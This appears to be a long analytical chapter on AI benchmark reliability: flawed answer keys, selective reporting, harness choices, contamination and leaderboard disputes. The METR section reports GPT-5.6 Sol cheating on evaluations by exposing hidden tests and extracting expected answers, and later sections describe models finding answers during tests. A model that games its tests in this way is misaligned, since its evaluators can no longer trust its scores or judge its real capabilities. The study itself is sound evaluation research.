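Baack and colleagues' most striking example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that remained popular after outsiders found serious faults in it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that experts could answer and current models could not. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went forward. Some 70,000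 attempts produced about 13,000 questions. Human reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, and the organisers published 2,500.

This procedure tends to let through questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer. Nearly all of these would pass the check, and they would make up around 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. The 5% is invented, and contributors often tried several versions of one question, but the calculation shows how a small share of mistakes can become a large one. Human reviewers then had to catch these mistakes, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

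In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that 29 ± 3.7% had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the auditors examined 321 questions with FutureHouse's own literature-search program and independent experts. They found that the literature supported about half of the official answers, and that the verdict on around 20% depended on interpretation.

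An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't necessarily wrong, because the paper may be. But The Decoder called the answers "wrong or misleading" in its full headline. Critics' claims, like developers' claims, lose their qualifiers when they reach the public.

By September the exam's organisers had revised their preprint and reported a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They said the figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to reject a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting errors. Both figures are still high for an exam whose answers are supposed to be indisputable.

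More than 60% of all mentions of the exam in the announcements came after FutureHouse's audit. The exam came out in January, so the months after the audit were about half of its first year. Mentions evidently didn't fall off, so the criticism didn't stop developers from using the exam. It may still have put some of them off, because new benchmarks usually take time to spread and the later share might have been higher without the audit.

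*HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, reports results for eight leading models. Their accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or official answer had been faulty. The errors had made all eight models look worse than they were, so flattering scores do not explain why developers kept using the original. A developer could reasonably say that its rivals faced the same wrong answers, and that switching to a corrected version would leave it unable to compare new results with earlier scores. This fits the prediction that a field organised around competition will keep using familiar tests whose faults are well known.

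That defence weakens as models improve. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly should score about 82%, and one that scores 90% has presumably learned some of the wrong answers. The best model listed in the organisers' 2026 paper, GPT-5, scored 25.3%, so this was not yet a practical concern.

The paper is a good example of a stabilised claim. Its review began two months before the audit and ended four months after it, and *Nature* published the paper in January 2026. The abstract describes each question's solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". In July 2026, Anthropic was still reporting scores on the exam in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

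In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue from this kind of persistence that measurement quality alone can't explain why people accept benchmarks. They point to companies' commercial and political interests, but also mention the simpler reason that nobody has a better alternative. The simpler reason explains a good deal in the case of Humanity's Last Exam, because a corrected edition came out only in February 2026 and won't be useful for comparing models until several developers have adopted it.

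### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for what is missing from the documents. They scored developers' reports on 186 models at release, and 248 later sources, mostly from independent evaluators, on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. On each topic, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent ones 2.64.

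The comparison favours the independent papers. Developers' reports were in the sample because they, or the models they described, had been released, and they scored zero on every topic they skipped. The independent papers were found by searching for these topics, and a peer-reviewed paper on bias will naturally explain how it measured bias. The scores also reflect only how fully people reported an evaluation, so a badly designed test can earn a 3.

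Changes in one company's reporting over time are more informative. Meta reported on bias in some detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Across the industry, reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers who spoke to the researchers said there were no reliable methods for some topics, such as privacy. That is a fair reason for not reporting on those topics, but it can't explain why companies stopped publishing figures they had published before. One employee at a developer said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad.

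*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, examined the reporting of capability scores. It combined public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks into one database and checked whether each result came with the minimum information needed to run the test again. For an ordinary benchmark, that minimum was two settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, it also included the harness, the plan of the evaluation and its limits. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries contained none.

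An exact zero is a little suspicious. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so a setting that a developer mentions in a footnote may be missing. The list of required settings is also narrow. System cards such as those for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra give effort levels, numbers of attempts and changes to the instructions, but a developer could publish all of that and still score zero for leaving out the temperature and the maximum length. The result is good evidence that an outsider with only the public databases couldn't repeat most tests, but weaker evidence that developers never disclose how they ran them.

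In the same database, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Outside confirmation, which was so important in establishing facts in the Californian laboratory, is therefore very rare for AI scores. Where several organisations had reported a result on the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the 5% the researchers allowed. That threshold did not account for chance variation, so some of the disagreements may be noise.

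Neither of these studies audits whether a developer's conclusion follows from the evidence in its own card, which is much harder than counting missing settings. For Anthropic's decision that Opus 5 had not reached its threshold for biological weapons, an auditor would have to list the tests behind the decision and ask which results would have reversed it. If no plausible result would have, the tests did not really support the conclusion. The auditor would also have to check each test's construct validity. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which slightly less than half came with neither an argument nor data to justify their construct validity. A developer that uses one of these unjustified benchmarks can report every setting correctly and still have little basis for a claim about an ability.

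### Outside papers err too

University research is an imperfect check on company announcements because it often tests models weaker than the best ones available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models on tasks in medicine, law, programming, education or science. They could compare the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time for 12,668 of these papers, using an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same company that is a generation newer and a tier higher.

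The size of the gap depends heavily on guessed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full stated when the tests took place. For the others, the researchers generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. They would treat a paper from March 2026 as having run its tests in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out. If the tests actually took place a year earlier, the paper would be penalised for not using a model that did not yet exist. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This suggests that 10.45 is too high, though the true figure for the whole literature could be above 3.52, since authors who report test dates may be unusually careful.

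The study used a language model from DeepSeek to decide which papers qualified and extract their details, because there were too many search results (112,303) to read by hand. Two people independently coded a sample, which the researchers used to correct their estimate of how many abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. The corrected estimate was 52.5%. The study therefore relies on a capability claim itself, that the model can read an abstract accurately, though it does report a check.

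The use of old models matters most when authors generalise from the results. A finding that GPT-4o mini gives poor diagnoses with a bare prompt may be correct, but it doesn't show that AI cannot diagnose patients, for much the same reason that a 62% score on one benchmark doesn't show that a model can program. Authors also leave out test conditions when they summarise their results, before any journalist sees the work. Of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on, but only 2.2% did so in the abstract.

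Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the tests, and a better model might fail the same task. They also don't know why researchers chose the models they did. Money is one likely reason, and a hospital that can afford only the cheaper model will want to know how that one performs. Still, developers' announcements tend to feature a new model under favourable conditions, and a reader who distrusts them and turns to academic papers may find a different bias, because those papers often test an older model with little elicitation.

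### The tests nobody published

Counting the benchmarks in release announcements can't identify tests that a developer ran but didn't report. Of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues examined, 27 had announcements with no benchmarks. Some may have been minor updates and others may have been models without impressive results, but readers can't tell which from the announcements.

Selective reporting of results can by itself make an ordinary model look superior. Suppose models M and N are equally good, and M's developer compares them on 50 benchmarks. If luck decides each comparison, M will win about 25. An announcement that lists 15 of these wins contains only true statements, but most readers would conclude that M is clearly ahead. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a communications team that asks for the model's strengths will get such a list. A developer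 can also test several versions of one model and report only the best result, which critics objected to when developers tried out private variants on Chatbot Arena.

Outsiders could count the missing results if developers published a list of planned tests before they had the scores. The *Evaluation Cards* database has a field for a link to such a plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. Because the database is new, the empty fields may be weak evidence of what developers would be willing to do. Developers could reasonably object that good benchmarks may come out after the list is fixed, and that competitors could learn from a public list what the next model is for.

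## What happens when the same model is measured again

A system card may state which harness and effort setting a developer used, but it doesn't show what the model would have scored with others. Finding out requires running the model again with one thing changed. These reruns are the closest that research on capability claims comes to a controlled experiment, because the model stays the same and any difference too large for chance must come from the test.

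### Attempts, votes and margins of error

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task each time it tries, and its attempts are independent of one another. The chance that it fails k times running is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, five independent attempts have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one correct answer. The 92% figure is a fair description of the model if the user can easily recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. A user who asks for a diagnosis five times and can't tell which answers are right still has only a 40% chance of picking a correct one.

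Testers can also score the model's most common answer across several attempts, a method called voting. If a question has only two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, the majority of five attempts will be right in only 32% of cases, so voting lowers the score. Voting raises the score to 68% if the model is right 60% of the time. It can also help a model that is right less than half the time when there are many possible wrong answers, because the mistakes will be scattered and the right answer may still be the most common.

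These calculations assume that every task is equally hard, which is never true of a benchmark. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest will score 40% however often it tries. The gap between the scores for one attempt and for several therefore helps show how unevenly difficulty is spread across the tasks. On SRE-Bench, four attempts raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 88.0% to 99.2%. If it had an 88% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its score would have risen to 99.98%, so a few of the tasks must be much harder for it than the average.

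Chance also affects a score through the number of tasks. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the true figure will lie within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time. For a test of 43 problems, the size of the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, a score of 50% has a standard error of 7.6 points. The range is then roughly 35% to 65%. For the fictitious model M, which solved 62% of benchmark B's 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points.

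A comparison of two models on the same tasks can be more precise, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose model M solves 30 tasks that model N misses, and N solves 20 that M misses. M leads by 10 tasks, or two points. The standard error of that lead is √50, or about 7 tasks, so the lead may well be due to chance.

Companies sometimes use "noise" to mean more than chance variation. The magazine Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five figures in Astra's launch post. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports OpenAI's reply to the magazine that most evaluations carry noise of a few points, depending on the snapshot, the harness and the run. Of these three, only the variation between runs is due to chance. Somebody chooses the snapshot and the harness, so averaging more runs will not remove their effect.

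### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games to establish a human baseline. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, not only on the share of games it solves.

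In September 2026, ARC Prize ran Astra on a set of games that it doesn't publish. It used six levels of reasoning effort and two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives all twelve scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
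| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to select what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off, a process OpenAI calls compaction. Astra did better in this harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper to run, with the 99.9% result costing $18,817 and the 62.7% result $26,098.

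The same harness scores much higher in all six pairs, so luck can't explain the gap. Smaller differences in the table are harder to interpret, because ARC Prize's testing policy provides for only one run at each setting. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and one run of each isn't enough to tell whether that was chance. (The same policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded.) The famous 99.9% is the best of six similar results. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which is the score at maximum effort.

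OpenAI had made the case for the second kind of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the test, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's staff noticed in the records that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

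OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that omits that reasoning gives a poor idea of what customers get. One could add that the people who played the games for ARC Prize also remembered what they had just been thinking. But OpenAI changed two settings and published only their combined effect, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

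ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison because a difference between two companies' models then can't come from their memory systems. It also has reason to distrust harnesses built for particular games. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In a reply that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for this test, but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of it. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but finds that acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

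Both positions seem sound, but they answer different questions. Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% is the right way to judge how far OpenAI's models had advanced since Sol, while the 99.9% is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with the features OpenAI sells. An identical interface will also hurt some models more than others, so it is not entirely neutral. The Decoder's own comparison of Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Opus 5 has a different flaw, because Sol played the public games and Opus 5 played the unpublished ones.

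The harness can matter even more than Astra's results suggest. Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, but the software company Agno reports scores between 94.8% and 100% for the same model on the public games, using its own agent harness. However, Agno ran these tests itself, and anyone who builds a harness can try it on the public games first, so its figures may be a poor guide to how Sol would do on new games.

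### From 99.9% to general intelligence

OpenAI said in its launch text that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. Many outlets compared this with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it did this too, and that it then described Astra as having reached human parity. The programmer Simon Willison, by contrast, gave both scores on his blog, along with their costs and an explanation of the harness.

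Others had left out the harness before the journalists did. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation doesn't mention that this result comes from the Provider Adapter harness. The summary at the top of ARC Prize's own post leaves it out too, and the post mentions it only further down. The Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement also changes Kamradt's "our" baseline to one set by OpenAI, and so credits the company with an outside organisation's measurement.

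The 96% is still a strong result, because ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, which leaves out everyone who gave up. But matching people at these games is a long way from artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared the age of AGI based on the 99.9%. ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. There was also some evidence that the improvement was limited to certain tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Astra the same score on its composite index as the model it replaced.

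### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI and ARC Prize at least agreed on what it meant to win a game, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had trouble deciding what counted as a success when it evaluated Sol in June 2026.

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model runs for ten hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

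P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. As in item response theory, σ turns the result into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability is 50%.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its usual harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

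Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours under METR's normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, with a 95% range from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. When METR discarded those attempts, it got 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks take only about a day. If Sol passes nearly all of them, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range METR tested, so the horizon depends on extending the curve far beyond that range. Discarding attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks.

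Each rule also rests on a doubtful assumption about the model. Sol may have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on, so counting every cheat as a failure probably makes it look weaker than it is. Counting cheats as successes confuses skill at breaking tests with skill at the work. Discarding them would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but a model is more likely to look for a way round a task it finds hard. METR's usual rule seems the most sensible for someone who wants work done as instructed, but it could falsely reassure a safety team worried about what Sol might manage if it stopped cheating.

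METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in what models can do. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended heavily on what METR expected of the model, when it was supposed to depend on the test. This is close to what Collins described as the experimenter's regress. It would have been hard to tell from this evidence if a model had leapt ahead of the trend.

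### The coding tests that OpenAI promoted and withdrew

A test can also mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from faults that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must repair the fault. Hidden tests, mostly written by the original programmers for their own fix, then check the repair. OpenAI found many of the tasks unfair, and in 2024 it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon routinely reported scores on it.

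In February 2026, OpenAI advised everyone to stop using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that nobody could have known. One task asked for a change to how a program draws diagrams, but its tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. Other tests checked for things the model hadn't been asked to do. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests covered three.

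The 59.4% refers only to the tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could fairly solve those, the highest fair score would be around 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit probably missed tests that accept wrong solutions, since tasks with such tests would seldom appear among a model's failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which makes it, had tried to guard against contamination by taking the 731 public tasks from projects with strict copyleft licences, which it hoped would deter developers from training on them. Within eight months, the best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the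 final judgement, found 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI reported problems with the test, because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

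The faults that the February audit found in the test are real, as anyone can check from the published examples, and they affected every company's models. The audit still invites suspicion because it started from the failures of OpenAI's own model, and a company whose model has stopped improving on a test has a motive to find fault with it. In July, however, OpenAI had to admit that advice it had given less than six months earlier was bad, which a company would not do for publicity. The fair criticism of OpenAI is that it recommended SWE-Bench Pro to the whole field before checking it as thoroughly as the test it was abandoning.

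The withdrawals also affect older claims. OpenAI says it uses such scores to inform its decisions about safety and release. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, and for a company that wants to notice dangerous abilities early, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it.

### Did the model already know the answer?

In the July figures, the engineers counted 482 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as sound. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Lax tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the other broken tasks it passed, the model apparently met requirements that the instructions omitted or misstated. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code, remembered them from its training, or found the answer during the test.

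A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for the test questions, though this will miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can't search the training data, but they can prompt the model to reproduce the test. For its February audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies on each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to elicit them. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and for the worst cases a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed the answer.

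The published examples vary in strength. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identification number and replied with the problem and the exact fix, which it could hardly have done without having seen them. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the comment was part of the old code that the fix removed, which any model attempting the task would be shown. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a third task is too strong, because the printed reply puts the right new lines before a step that they should follow. GPT-5.2 had also been given a hint about what the fix was for, though it probably did remember something, since it included a check on the password that the hint doesn't mention.

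A model that recites an answer has almost certainly seen it, but a model may also have seen an answer it doesn't recite, either because it learned the gist without the exact words or because the questioner didn't find the right prompt. Recitation also doesn't show how much the model's score rose from having seen the answer. OpenAI reports evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen, but doesn't estimate the effect on their scores. Its conclusion that progress on the benchmark no longer reflects meaningful progress in programming is plausible, but a handful of recited fixes isn't enough to establish it.

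Comparing scores on public and secret tasks can measure the effect of exposure to the public ones only if the two sets are equally hard, and often they aren't. ARC Prize considers its public ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the unpublished ones and expects lower scores on them. In the official harness, however, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, which uses the unpublished set. Exposure to the public games would produce this pattern, but chance might too. The 5.5-point difference is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize tolerates when it verifies outside submissions.

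Answers that a model finds during the test are easier to study, because testers can close the loophole and run the test again. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reran SWE-bench Pro in a stricter harness that cut off several ways of finding answers. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one. If the stricter harness had simply made honest work harder, Opus 4.6 should have lost more. Cursor also had no commercial reason to publish the largest drop for its own product. A team from three Chinese institutions found something similar with a corrected edition of the benchmark, on which one of the highest-ranked models fell by 21.48 points (Vaughan, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*).

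### When two measurements disagree

Cursor could run the same model in both harnesses. An outsider who wants to check a developer's score usually has only one, because developers rarely publish their harness and settings in full. When the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, set up its own tests on SWE-Bench Pro, it sensibly started by reproducing the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's own coding agent (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). A match doesn't guarantee that the set-up treats other companies' models equally well, but it makes a gross mistake less likely.

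Without such a check, a failure to reproduce a score may be the outsider's fault as easily as the developer's. The outsider's harness caused much of the trouble with Sol and ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores improved significantly after Epoch changed its harness, test environments and length limits for the benchmark in February 2026. Anyone who had compared Epoch's earlier results with a developer's might have accused the developer of exaggerating.

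Some differences in procedure are harmless. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic once used 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch calculated that its own exclusions would lower one model's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%, whereas dropping difficult tasks would have raised it.

Better access helps evaluators, but the developer decides who gets it. For METR's evaluation of Sol, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning, instructions for setting up the harness, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. In return, METR needed OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to approve what it published. METR says they changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

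Two parties with different scores for a model could resolve much of their disagreement by running it in each other's harness. If their scores swap too, they can change one setting at a time until they find the cause. If each party still gets its original score, they are probably testing different versions of the model, which only the developer can check.

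## Three public disputes followed from claim to outcome

Developers and their critics argue in public more often than they cooperate to swap harnesses. Sociologists such as Collins study scientific controversies because people who disagree have to spell out assumptions they would normally leave unsaid. These sociologists ask who made the first claim, who objected and on what evidence, how the other side answered, and why the argument stopped. The same questions apply to AI, where the best-known disputes concern a leaderboard, a mathematics test and a series of supposed scientific discoveries.

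### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor to the site types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, converts these votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. If two models have ratings A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

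1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should therefore win about 64% of their contests.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. One of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on the Arena. Users were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. It soon came out that Meta had entered a variant optimised for conversation, which was different from the version people were downloading. The score was genuine, since voters had preferred the variant, but it didn't measure the version users had.

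The argument then spread from Meta to the leaderboard itself. LMArena allowed companies to test variants privately and publish a score only for the one they preferred. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models, and found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on a separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main one, and university laboratories had none.

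Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than its rivals. That gave them a motive to find fault, but LMArena, which disputes many of their figures in its reply, doesn't dispute the 27 variants.

Private testing can raise a company's score even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose each of N variants has the same true rating R, and chance moves each measured rating up or down with a standard error of s. A company that publishes only the highest can expect a rating of

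R + c(N) × s

where c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equal variants will thus score about two standard errors above its true level. Any single variant has only about a 2% chance of being that lucky, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 27 will be.

The size of s depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes and evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. Choosing the best of 27 then adds about 13 points. A model with a 13-point lead wins just under 52% of contests. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places when ratings are close.

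Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since a company that publishes the higher of two scores takes advantage of that noise. LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points calculated above for 50 variants.

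The paper's estimates are much larger and don't agree with each other. A summary of its findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Both come from simulations, and LMArena complains that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Singh and colleagues also let the simulated variants differ in quality, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model. LMArena considers that a benefit of private testing, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This defence is fair when a company releases the variant it chose, which Meta hadn't done.

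LMArena also argues that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. If the test votes still count towards the rating, however, the inflation only shrinks as their share of the total falls. After 3,000 test votes and 3,000 new ones, half of the 13 points would remain. LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This would warn readers about the inflation, but LMArena might remove the warning while some inflation remained.

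Some of the other disagreements were about what words meant. LMArena said the paper put open models' share of Arena activity at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which people can download without getting everything used to build them. These add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agreed on the numbers but defined "open" differently. They also disagreed about whether the policy on private testing was secret. LMArena said it had published its rules in March 2024 and had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also said a future version of the policy would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules were not clear enough.

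The NeurIPS conference later accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The accepted version's abstract refers to Meta only as "one provider". According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had attributed the difficulty of reproducing Llama 4's results to differences between cloud services. About nine months after Llama 4's release, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, gave the Financial Times a different explanation. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "results were fudged a little bit", and reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

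LeCun was leaving to start his own company and openly criticised how Meta ran its AI work, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But his account fits what users had already discovered about the Arena. Branford and Kraft treat the remark as an admission that Meta manipulated its results, which seems fair for the Arena score. For Meta's other benchmarks, the remark is one man's brief description, and he didn't say how much the scores had gained.

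### What o3 scored on FrontierMath

The dispute over OpenAI's o3 model began with a similar gap between the model that was tested and the one that customers received. Epoch AI had introduced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2% on it. On 20 December, OpenAI presented o3 and reported that it had scored 25.2%.

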